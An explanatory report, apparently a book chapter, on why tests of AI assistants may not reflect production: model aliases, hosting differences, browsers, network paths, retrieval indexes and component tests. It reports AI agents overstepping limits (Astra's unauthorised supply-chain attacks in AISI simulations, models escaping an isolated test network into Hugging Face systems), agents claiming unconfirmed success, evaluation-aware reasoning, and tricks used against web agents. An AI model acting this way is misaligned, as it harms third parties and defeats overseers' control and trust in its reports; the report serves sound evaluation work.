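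The company can test the deadline by deliberately delaying the filter until it times out and checking what the user receives. In production, it can count the replies that went out unchecked, using the error entry on a service like Microsoft's, and replace the assumed 2% with the measured share.

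## Model revision and serving configuration

The company may rent the model behind its assistant from a provider, as many companies do. Its software requests the model by name, and the provider decides which weights and settings that name refers to. The system in production can therefore differ from the one the company tested, even if the company hasn't changed its own code.

### What a name leaves open

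Providers commonly offer two kinds of model name. A dated snapshot, such as "assistant-2026-03-01", should always refer to the same model revision. An alias, such as "assistant-latest", refers to whichever revision the provider currently recommends. If the company tests the alias in March and the provider moves it to a new revision in April, the 500 refusals came from a model that customers no longer use. Using a snapshot name prevents this, but the name fixes only the weights. The provider can still change the numerical precision, the sampling software or the safeguards, and in 2025 a misrouting fault at Anthropic degraded replies without any new revision.

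A new revision of a model can matter as much as a new product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview through simulated attacks on computer networks. The later checkpoint completed a simulation called Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who relied on AISI's first report would have underestimated the later checkpoint, which had the same model name.

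OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with older models and warns that the older models' scores may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. Two published scores for GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore come from different versions of the model.

Some requests may go to a different model altogether. Suppose the assistant's main model fails on 0.1% of harmful requests, and a router sends requests to a cheaper fallback model when the main servers are full. If the fallback fails on 2% of harmful requests and receives 5% of them, the overall failure rate is

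0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%,

almost twice what the company would measure at a quiet time of day.

The same revision can also treat two accounts differently. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk, and one of the system's safeguards combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. A tester with a new account has no such history, so the results show only how the system treats users with no flags or earlier warning signs.

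### Claude Code in spring 2026

For about six weeks in March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The changes did not affect the API or the model weights, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Users could choose another level in Claude Code, but most stayed on the default. Fortune (2026) reported that people on the Pro plan couldn't change it in the desktop app or in Cowork, a related product. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

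Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so at each turn the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits. The second change, which Anthropic released on 26 March, should have deleted old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude continued to work with less and less of this record, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

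On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the line on 20 April.

Anthropic's evaluations had correctly shown that the lowered effort setting gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company misjudged which of the two its users cared about, so this was not really a failure of testing. The deletion bug got past code reviews, automated tests of the whole product and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test suite that starts every task in a fresh session would never trigger it. An unrelated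 change to how the program displays reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

A customer who tested Opus 4.6 through the API during those weeks would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public build, and will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

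### Which system the published tests describe

The Astra system card reports results for several configurations under one name.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | What the testers ran |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests based on difficult production conversations | The model without system-level safeguards |
| Safety for users under 18 | The model with its protections for teenagers |
| Jailbreaks | The main model without production safeguards |
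| Malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads (Gray Swan, a security company) | A checkpoint with safeguards enabled |
| Honesty about coding work | The model without the standard developer prompt |
| Strategic deception (Apollo Research, an outside evaluator) | A near-final version |
| Most tests of advanced biology | The released model and a "helpful-only" version, which rarely refuses |

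OpenAI ran the same workplace tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is on by default and tells the agent when to ask the user before acting. The policy reduced the rate of unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised payments, from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Sol's rate was therefore 5.5 times Astra's without the policy, but only 2.7 times in the configuration that users get. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, did slightly worse than Sol without the policy and slightly better with it, though gaps of about one point could be chance.

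Safety training can make a capability look smaller than it is. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% if refusals count as wrong and 90% if they count as right. The expert baseline was 80%, so Astra falls below it only if refusals count as wrong. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper bound.

OpenAI describes the version that Apollo Research tested as representative of the final one, but a reader has to take this on trust. Test behaviour also varies with the model's settings. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 50.6% of samples, compared with 41.1% one level lower. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Developers can also test the wrong configuration. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured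 the original runs.

AISI tested Astra before its release and published its own results on 28 September 2026. The institute gave the model difficult security exercises inside a simulation and recorded whether it attacked software projects outside the exercise. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which should block such activity, were off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, but it faced a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

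The result is good evidence that this version of Astra, without the classifiers, will sometimes exceed its authority in a simulated exercise. We can't infer from it how often the public service does so. The classifiers would probably stop some attacks. Astra also often asked for permission and got only an automated reply to use its best judgement, whereas a real user could have said no.

AISI considers the simulation the main limitation of the test, because Astra often suspected that its surroundings were fake. If Astra attacked only targets that it correctly believed were simulated, the test is weak evidence of how it would treat real ones. But other models have wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before acting on them, so real systems are little safer if a model attacks only what it believes is simulated.

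The wording of the task made an even larger difference than the choice of model. In the AISI results in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. That is a thirtyfold difference, compared with less than fivefold between Astra and Sol.

AISI switches off classifiers and allows internet access in some tests because it wants to measure what the models can do in the conditions a capable attacker would have. This can make a test more dangerous than production. In an exercise in July, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The models involved were Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither is on sale in the configuration that AISI tested, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during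 cyber testing*.

A later AISI test gives strong evidence about what a model can do on one simulated network, but weak evidence about what it can do in real use. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. This puts its success rate on that network above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several differences from real use: AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, no human defenders were watching, some Windows protections were off, and a router error gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended. However, a larger budget or a better harness might have made the model more capable.

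### One open-weight model at several hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can host the model and sell access to it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the output of 31 such services, run by nine companies, with the output of Meta's published weights for four Llama models. Eleven of the services gave detectably different output. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, from summer 2024, were as follows.

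| Host | Continuing Wikipedia text | Writing code | Following chat instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Different | Different | Different |
| Perplexity | Different | Different | Different |
| Fireworks | No difference found | Different | Different |
| Groq | No difference found | Different | No difference found |
| Azure, Deepinfra, Together | No difference found | No difference found | No difference found |

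A customer who checked only Wikipedia text would have approved Fireworks and Groq. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Its replies were also less varied than they should have been.

The test can't identify the cause, which might be quantisation, a watermark or a mistake in the sampling settings. Only two hosts disclosed a change that could affect output. One of them, Together, said it used quantisation, and it still passed every test. Liang co-founded Together, and the paper states that the company knew nothing about the work before publication.

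Different output isn't necessarily worse. Differences in coding accuracy between services correlated only moderately with the measured distance (R² = 0.39). These results show that hosts can differ, but they are no guide to which one to use today, because the hosts have had two years to change their systems.

### Checking the served model from outside

Gao and colleagues designed their test for customers who can see only the text of replies. A company using it would choose about 25 prompts and collect ten replies to each from a reference, which is either a trusted copy of the weights or the provider's API on the day of the safety test. It would later collect ten replies to each prompt from the production service. If the two models are the same, replies from different sets should resemble each other as much as replies from the same set do.

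The test measures resemblance by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token. Call this count k. If y and y′ are two reference replies to a prompt and z and z′ are two production replies, the distance between the models is

D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where E is the average over many pairs. Statisticians call this the maximum mean discrepancy.

In response to the request for the novel, the assistant's first token was "Sorry" 88% of the time at temperature 1 and 98% of the time at temperature 0.5. If only first tokens are compared, two replies at temperature 1 match with probability 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.789, two at temperature 0.5 match with probability 0.961, and one from each temperature match with probability 0.865. The distance between the two sets of replies is 0.789 + 0.961 − 2 × 0.865, or about 0.02. To test whether such a distance could be due to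 chance, the company pools the replies, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a split gives a distance at least as large.

With ten replies per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected quantised or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling FP16 from full precision. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time. It caught swaps between Llama models about three times in four, and every other swap to a different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

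A pass is therefore only moderate evidence that nothing has changed. The test compares tokens position by position, so it can't distinguish a model that writes "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally often from one that writes "New Angeles" and "Los York" equally often. It is also poor at finding faults that affect a small share of traffic. If a fraction ε of requests goes to the wrong model, the measured distance is ε² times the distance between the two models. Anthropic's misrouting initially affected 0.8% of requests, which would make the distance about 16,000 times smaller than if every request went to the wrong model.

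Customers with their own copy of the weights can also use a test by Zhu and colleagues, described in *DiFR* (2025). It takes one reply per prompt from the API and typically 100 from the local copy, then scores each reply by how highly the local model ranks its tokens. If the models are the same, the API reply's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of scores. Most of the replies are generated on the customer's own machines rather than through the API. This test also usually misses rare faults, because it takes only one API reply per prompt.

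If the API returns token probabilities, the company can compare them directly with those from its own copy. Estimating an 88% probability to within one point by sampling takes about 4,000 replies, while the API can return the probability in one. Rounding can change the probabilities slightly, so the company should first measure how much they vary between servers that it knows are running the right model. The comparison can miss faults in the sampling step, because a service may calculate the probabilities correctly and then choose the wrong token.

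*DiFR* describes a way to verify models despite numerical noise. Unlike the two text-based tests, it relies on a random seed that the provider and the checker share. The checker runs the reference model over the provider's reply and uses the seed to work out which token the sampler should have chosen at each step. Rounding will change a few near-ties, but the wrong model should produce mismatches much more often. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of tokens mismatch with the right model and 5% with a quantised copy. In a 300-token reply, the checker would expect 1.5 mismatches from the right model and 15 from the copy. Flagging replies with seven or more mismatches would then raise a false alarm about once in a thousand replies and miss the copy less than 1% of the time. A shared seed can therefore make one reply informative, but the method needs the provider's cooperation and a trusted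 copy of the weights, which customers of closed models don't have.

A provider could remove the statistical doubt by supplying a cryptographic proof that a particular model had produced a particular output. Generating such proofs has been prohibitively slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier.

Even a perfect check of the weights would have passed during all six weeks of the Claude Code complaints. To catch changes that such a check misses, the company has to send its prompts through the finished product, with the default settings and an ordinary customer account, and leave some sessions idle before continuing them. If it repeats the comparison every week with a 1% false-alarm rate, it has about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should confirm any alarm with fresh replies before blaming the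 provider.

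## Browser, network path and knowledge corpus

Even when the company has fixed the model revision and every setting, the web pages and documents its assistant reads can differ between the test and production.

### What differs in the browser

Suppose the assistant can book a courier on a delivery company's website when a customer returns something. The testers run it in a newly installed browser with a large window and no account. In production, it runs in customers' own browsers. If the viewport (the visible area of the page) is narrow, the site may switch to a mobile layout and hide the booking link in a menu. Another browser version may display the date field differently, and an ad blocker may remove part of the page. A logged-in customer may see a saved address instead of an empty form.

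These differences change the screenshot or page text that the model receives. They can also block its clicks, for example when a cookie banner covers the "Book" button.

A test can be harder than production. A new browser has no saved cookies, so the cookie banner appears in every test run, while a returning customer may have dismissed it months ago.

*WebPageBench* (2026) isolates such differences by changing one page control at a time. For example, it presents the same task with either a pop-up calendar or the browser's built-in date field. It also records events on the page, and agents claimed success far more often than those records confirmed.

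In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on web and phone tasks with and without common disturbances, such as pop-ups, late-loading content and misleading labels. Every agent completed fewer tasks with the disturbances, and the best agent's completion rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. Disturbances to timing reduced performance the most, and changes in appearance the least. Two phone agents each completed 40% of the undisturbed tasks, but with disturbances one completed 25.7% and the other 8.6%. There were only 35 phone tasks, so these rates represent nine successes and three.

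The disturbances also made every agent less safe. Anthropic's computer-use agent avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of undisturbed runs and 78.6% of disturbed ones. Because the researchers added the disturbances deliberately, these figures don't measure how often customers would see such failures.

Wu and colleagues counted a task as complete if any of three attempts succeeded, but a customer may ask only once. The best agent completed 71.4% of tasks by this measure. Its single-attempt rate could be as low as 34%, if every task is equally hard and the attempts are independent, or as high as 71.4%, if each task either always succeeds or always fails.

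Researchers have studied login state less. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) notes that most robustness studies use artificial or temporary changes and few examine the lasting, personal state of a user's apps. For example, a new test account has no half-finished orders that could confuse the agent.

Many sites also try to detect automated visitors. *Broken Gates* (2026) counted about 36,000 uses of bot-detection services across 350,174 landing pages, or about one for every ten pages. These services are probably more common where agents work, because sites tend to put them on login pages and forms, which the survey mostly missed. However, a site that loads a detection service doesn't necessarily act on its results.

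A site that blocks an agent may not return an error. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) describes pages that arrive with the usual success code but contain only a challenge screen, or a product list stuck on "Loading". The agent might then tell a customer that the shop has nothing in stock. *GUI-Robust* (2025) treats a request for human help as the correct response to a login page or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out). An unattended test would count a run that ends in such a request as a failure, but in production the customer could log in and let the agent continue.

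Websites also change after a test. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026) compared saved pages from the early 2010s with their live versions in November 2025, using 100 pages on which the fact to extract had stayed the same. With GPT-4o, existing extraction methods scored about 15% lower on the live pages, and the paper's own method scored 8% lower. The new page designs probably caused most of the loss. Pages would usually change much less between a company's test and its release.

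### Live and simulated websites

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Human judges found success rates from 28% to 61%. Developers had reported rates near 90% for some recent agents on an older benchmark, WebVoyager.

WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web both use live websites, so the difference between their scores is not a gap between simulated and live sites. WebVoyager's tasks were easier, and its automatic judge often counted failed tasks as successes. A simple agent that ran a Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues also left out sites with strong bot protection, so their scores may still be too high for an agent that has to use such sites.

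Later scores vary widely. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best of 22 combinations of model and harness completed 42.3% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) reports 52.4% for a system built on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. *CUAWright* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 completed 77.5% of a set of live-web tasks through the paper's proposed interface and 33.5% through a conventional screenshot-based one.

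The choice of judge also affects such comparisons. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) rescored recorded runs with a judge that required evidence of success instead of one that predicted whether the agent had succeeded. Rescoring could remove most of one agent's reported lead over another without changing which ranked higher.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as placing orders and applying for jobs, across 144 live sites. Its software let each agent use the real site but blocked the final request, so no order went through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%, far below their reported scores on established benchmarks in controlled environments. The tasks also differed from those in the earlier benchmarks, so the gap can't be attributed to live sites alone. Some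 agents got stuck on bot checks, while GPT-5.4 often gave up early.

GPT-5.4's success rate on live sites therefore ranges from 6.5% to 77.5%, depending on the tasks, the interface and the judging. Newer models may do much better, but their scores will depend on the same choices. Testing on live sites is not enough to predict the company's success rate if its customers' requests differ from the test tasks.

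A simulation can overstate success and still rank systems correctly. In *AdvSim2Real* (2026), a model acting as judge counted more successes for four versions of an agent than strict checks in a real browser did, but both methods ranked the versions in the same order. The evidence is modest because it covers only four versions.

An agent can seem cautious in a safety test when it is only confused. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) tried to trick agents into disclosing personal data or granting permissions. The tricks worked less often on pages from 26 real websites than on synthetic ones, mainly because the agents couldn't cope with the more complex pages. Suppose that, of 100 attempts, 35 succeed, 15 are refused, and the agent gets lost in the other 50. The attack success rate is 35% overall, but 70% if the runs where the agent got lost are excluded. In the study, the rate excluding such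 runs stayed above 70% on the real sites, in line with the synthetic pages. A more capable agent might get lost less often and so fall for more of the tricks.

### The network path

When an agent opens a page, a name server translates the site's name into a numerical address. The request may then pass through the company's proxies and filters, and the site's response can depend on where the request came from. The site might show prices in pounds to a visitor from London and in dollars to one from Virginia, and block a visitor from a country it doesn't serve.

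Name servers can also affect what an agent's actions do. The same name might lead to a practice copy of the refund database in the test environment and to the real one in production. If the test environment uses the wrong name server, a test refund could pay out real money.

Whether a website blocks an AI agent can depend on where the agent's requests come from. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), researchers set up websites with several anti-bot tools and sent automated visitors to them. One tool let through visitors that identified themselves as automated, because it blocked only known data centres and the visitors came from university addresses. A company's agents could likewise pass every test run from its office and then be blocked when they run in a cloud data centre.

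A small test can also miss the effect of rate limits. Suppose the courier's website accepts 60 requests a minute from each IP address, and each agent makes ten a minute. A single test agent never reaches the limit. In production, 20 agents behind one proxy make 200 requests a minute, and the site rejects 140 of them.

In *AgentHeal* (2026), server failures and exhausted quotas last for the whole task, so the agent has to find another source, such as a mirror or an archive, instead of retrying. Using another source is useful for research, but a support assistant that reads an archived page may quote an old price.

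Access to websites can also change after a test. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Cloudflare, which handles over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Crawlers collect pages in bulk, so the change may not affect an agent booking a courier, but one provider's decision can alter access to many sites at once.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that a failure on a live site may come from the agent or from the site blocking it. Testers should count these failures separately, because a better model may not get past a blocked address.

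Sometimes testers want an agent to have no network access. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in an environment that it meant to isolate from the internet. The models found a way out through an internal service that supplied software packages, and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reached the internet on 8 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious internal activity until 19 July, according to its report on the incident. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations.

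A test record that lists "no internet access" may therefore describe only what the testers intended. If the isolation fails, an agent may find the answers online and get a high score without having the skill. Blocking access that a task requires can make a model look weaker than it is. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a training task that needed files from Google Drive while blocking its access to the internet.

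Testers can check isolation by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment, but this covers only the routes they try. At OpenAI, network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to connect, but the agent then found an indirect route. Testers therefore also need to log outgoing traffic, including traffic from any service the agent can use, and keep the log where the agent can't alter it.

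### The knowledge corpus

A support assistant usually reads only a few passages from its knowledge corpus for each question. Software cuts the documents into short passages called chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors, and an index stores the results. When a customer asks a question, the software turns it into a vector q and compares it with each chunk's vector d, often using

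similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

It then adds the most similar chunks to the prompt.

Suppose the company cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30. The testers build a fresh index from the current documents. The production index receives new documents automatically, but nobody removes old ones, so it still contains the 60-day policy. A customer asks whether they can return a kettle after 45 days.

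| Chunk | Similarity to the question | In the test index? | In the production index? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Return any item within 60 days for a full refund." | 0.84 | No | Yes |
| "We refund items up to 30 days after delivery." | 0.79 | Yes | Yes |

If the software fetches one chunk, the assistant correctly answers "no" in the test and wrongly answers "yes" in production. The model follows the document it receives both times. Running more questions against the test index can't reveal the fault, and an average score in production might hide it if few customers ask about returns between 31 and 60 days.

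Other retrieval settings can change the answer too:

- **Chunking.** Fetching two chunks would give the model both policies, but it could tell which was current only if the chunks included dates. If the heading "Withdrawn on 1 March" ends up in a separate chunk, the model may never see it.
- **Embedding model.** If the company changes the embedding model for questions but doesn't rebuild the index, the similarity scores become meaningless.
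- **Index settings.** Large indexes often use a faster, approximate search, which can miss a chunk that an exact search of a small test index would find.
- **Access permissions.** A tester with a staff account may get a correct answer from an internal guide that customers can't access.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classes an out-of-date index as a fault in how a system fits together, separate from a change in the model because it needs a different remedy. Bajaj also discusses Air Canada's chatbot, which told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline had no such policy, and a Canadian tribunal found it liable. Bajaj attributes the failure to the lack of any check against current policies. Such a check would also catch the kettle answer, unless it relied on the same out-of-date index.

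In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured how much the retriever, the software that finds documents, matters when the model and corpus stay fixed. They gave each model 830 difficult research questions and 100,195 web documents to search. The two retrievers were BM25, which matches words, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares vectors.

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain |
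|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 22.4 points |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 points |

For o3 and GPT-5, changing the retriever made about twice as much difference as changing the model. A company that tests with one retriever and ships another could therefore badly misjudge its assistant's accuracy, even with the same documents.

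How the software cuts documents also matters. To save money, Chen and colleagues showed the models only the first 512 tokens of each document, although the average document had more than 5,000 words. For 13.5% of the questions, this removed the answer from every document that annotators had marked as containing it.

The effect of freezing the corpus is harder to isolate. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tests research products that search the live web alongside models that can search only a copy of Wikipedia from July 2026. The two groups also use different search tools and workflows, so their scores don't show how much the live data matters.

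*OpenBioRQ* (2026) reran three models on biomedical questions after five days, at temperature 0 but with live data sources. Scores on individual questions changed only moderately, but 46.5% of the questions near the pass mark switched between pass and fail. The paper withdraws an earlier estimate of the benchmark's stability and attributes the instability to changes in the live sources and erratic tool use. It assumes that the models' output was repeatable at temperature 0, but server load may have affected the output too.

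### Frozen and live environments

A frozen environment lets testers repeat a test and compare systems fairly. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses simulated websites because product listings and review counts on real ones change, which would make the correct answers outdated. Testers can also change one thing at a time to see what caused an error, which is the purpose of *StressWeb* (2026). *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) publishes a hash of its fixed set of 1,062 documents. A hash is a short code calculated from the contents, so anyone who rebuilds the set can compare hashes to check that the documents match.

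Live environments include conditions that a frozen copy leaves out. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) acknowledges that its self-hosted sites lack personal recommendations, changing content and connections to outside services. But live tests are hard to repeat. Zhang and colleagues warn that the sites in ClawBench may change their layout, vary by region or account, or show different versions to different visitors. Live tests also go out of date. Xue and colleagues found that 47% of the 650 tasks they checked from an older benchmark were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions.

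Some researchers try to combine the advantages of both. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds pop-ups, cookie prompts and simulated network delays to fixed websites, but it covers only the disturbances its designers anticipate. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests agents on past versions of websites, so researchers don't have to wait years to see how agents handle redesigns.

The right test environment depends on the claim. To show that a new model revision finds the correct policy more often than the old one, the company should test both on the same frozen corpus. To claim that 90% of courier bookings succeed, it must test on live sites, using browsers like those its customers use and the production network path, and repeat the test as these change. If the live score falls while the frozen score stays steady, the cause is probably in the browser, the network or the documents.

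A frozen corpus should still be a copy of the corpus used in production, including its faults. A snapshot of the company's production index would contain the withdrawn refund policy, so a question about a 45-day return would expose the error every time the company ran the test with production retrieval settings.

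## Why component tests may not carry over to the whole system

The company could test its assistant's search software, model, refund service and content filter separately. Each would be a component test, which examines one part of a system with the others absent or replaced by stand-ins. An end-to-end test sends a request through the whole system. Component tests are quicker and cheaper, but an assistant can pass all of them and still fail when its parts run together.

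### Two conditions for relying on component tests

Engineers usually test the parts of a system first, then groups of parts, then the whole. Each stage relies on earlier results and tests only what is new. Richard and colleagues identify two conditions for this to work. A part must behave in the system much as it did in its own test, with only limited departures that engineers can trace to the assembly. Engineers must also be able to work out the system's behaviour from its parts and their specified interactions. In practice, each part must receive the kind of input it received in testing, and someone must have specified how the parts interact.

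Richard and colleagues argue that groups of agents in military command break both conditions. A single agent with memory and tools can break them too.

Suppose the testers gave the search software 1,000 questions typed by customers, and it found the right policy for 99% of them. In the assembled assistant, the model writes the search queries, so the software no longer receives the kind of query it was tested on. When a customer complains that a kettle leaks and asks for a refund, the model searches for "leaking kettle repair". The software correctly returns the repair guide for that query, but the customer's request called for the refund policy.

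Memory also changes the inputs. Suppose the assistant noted in an earlier session that a customer "probably has a trade account". In the next session, the model treats the note as a fact and applies the wrong refund terms. A test that starts with an empty memory can't catch this error. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, a military system passes its picture of events from one watch officer to the next. The picture mixes observations with the system's own inferences, and the new officer can't tell them apart. The software hasn't changed, so current practice doesn't call for a new test.

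Interactions between components are hard to specify because an agent decides as it runs which tool to call next and what to send. In ordinary software, programmers fix the interface between two parts in advance, and testers can check each exchange against it. An agent with six tools can make five calls in 6⁵ = 7,776 different sequences, not counting differences in what each call sends.

Some faults appear only when components are combined. Richard and colleagues describe three agents that separately plan supplies, a strike and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound, but the plans assume different troop positions and timetables, so they don't work together. The company could have a similar problem if its harness split long jobs among several copies of the model. If a user asked for a chapter of a copyrighted novel, each copy might receive a request for one paragraph and treat it as a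 short quotation. Each reply would pass a test on its own, but together the replies would give the user the whole chapter.

An error can also gain credibility as one agent after another repeats it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that early errors compound in long plans, where there is no correct answer to check against.

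### Five parts that each work 99% of the time

Suppose a refund request passes through five parts, each of which works 99% of the time. If every part is needed and failures are independent, the whole system works

0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1%

of the time. It fails almost five times as often as any one part. If an agent uses all five parts four times in one job, the job succeeds only 0.99²⁰ ≈ 81.8% of the time.

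The true figure may be higher or lower, depending on what happens when the parts work together.

| What happens in the assembled system | Requests that succeed |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 95.1% |
| No two parts ever fail on the same request | 95.0% |
| All five parts fail on the same requests | 99.0% |
| Later steps repair half of each part's failures | 97.5% |
| Each of the four handovers between parts also fails 1% of the time | 91.4% |
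| The fifth part works on only 90% of what the others send it | 86.5% |

A shared cause, such as a very long pasted document, can make several parts fail on the same request. If each part still works 99% of the time, this overlap raises the system's success rate because the failures affect fewer requests. As long as nothing else goes wrong, that rate must then be between 95% and 99%, whether or not the failures are independent.

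Shared causes have the opposite effect on safeguards, because only one safeguard has to work. In the earlier example, the model complied with 1% of harmful requests and the filter missed 1% of harmful replies, which gave a combined rate of 0.01%. If the same unusual wording defeats both, the rate could be as high as 1%. The company can't determine the actual rate by testing the model and the filter separately.

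Component tests can also understate a system's reliability, because they don't show how later components recover from earlier errors. For example, the model may notice that a search result is irrelevant and search again. But such recovery can also hide faults, as it did when Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation of Claude in August 2025.

Handovers between components add failures that neither component has on its own. If the model sends "20" to mean £20 and the refund service reads it as 20 pence, both can pass their own tests and the customer still gets the wrong refund.

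When every part is needed, the exact success rate is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A₅ | A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄),

where Aᵢ means that part i works. Each term after the first is the chance that a part works on requests that all the earlier parts have handled correctly. A component test measures how often a part works on the testers' inputs, which may be very different. In the last row of the table, four parts keep their 99% and the fifth falls to 90%, which gives 0.99⁴ × 0.9 ≈ 86.5%.

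### Patches that fail on a live server

*SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) measured how often code fails in a running system despite passing its other tests. The study used 53 programming tasks built from real changes to the serving program SGLang, and 11 AI models attempted each task three times. For 19 of the tasks, the hidden tests included end-to-end tests, which start a server, load the required model and send it requests through a public interface.

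The models wrote 627 patches for those 19 tasks. Of these, 69.4% passed when scoring left out the end-to-end tests, but only 45.9% passed when it included them. About a third of the patches that had looked correct failed on a live server. Four of the tasks had only end-to-end tests, so their patches passed automatically when those tests were left out. Without those four tasks, the figures are 61.4% and 38.6%, so the gap is almost the same.

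The gap came mostly from tasks with few other tests. One task, in which the models had to add support for Gemma 4, had only two tests besides the end-to-end ones. Sixteen of its 33 patches passed both but could not serve the model correctly. In the published counts, 51% of the patches that passed all the other tests failed end to end on the eight tasks with one to seven such tests, compared with 7% on the seven tasks with eight or more. The tasks differ in other ways too, but this suggests that a thorough set of lower-level tests can catch much of what an end-to-end test would.

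Removing tests of any kind makes it easier for a patch to pass, so Williams and colleagues also ran a matched comparison. On 12 tasks with 396 patches, they scored the patches once without 38 end-to-end tests and once without 38 other tests from the same tasks. They repeated this 10,000 times with different random choices of tests. On average, 16.1 more patches passed without the end-to-end tests and 8.0 more passed without the others. The difference in pass rate is 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 4.3, so the comparison doesn't show whether an end-to-end test catches more faults than another test.

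Among the tasks that need a GPU, pass rates were 20.8 percentage points lower when the tests involved stored state and 29.0 points lower when they involved overlapping operations. This fits the argument about memory and interactions, but such tasks may simply be harder, and only six involved overlapping operations. All the results are for software that runs AI models, so the percentages may not apply to a support assistant. They also don't measure safety.

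### Safety scores inside a harness

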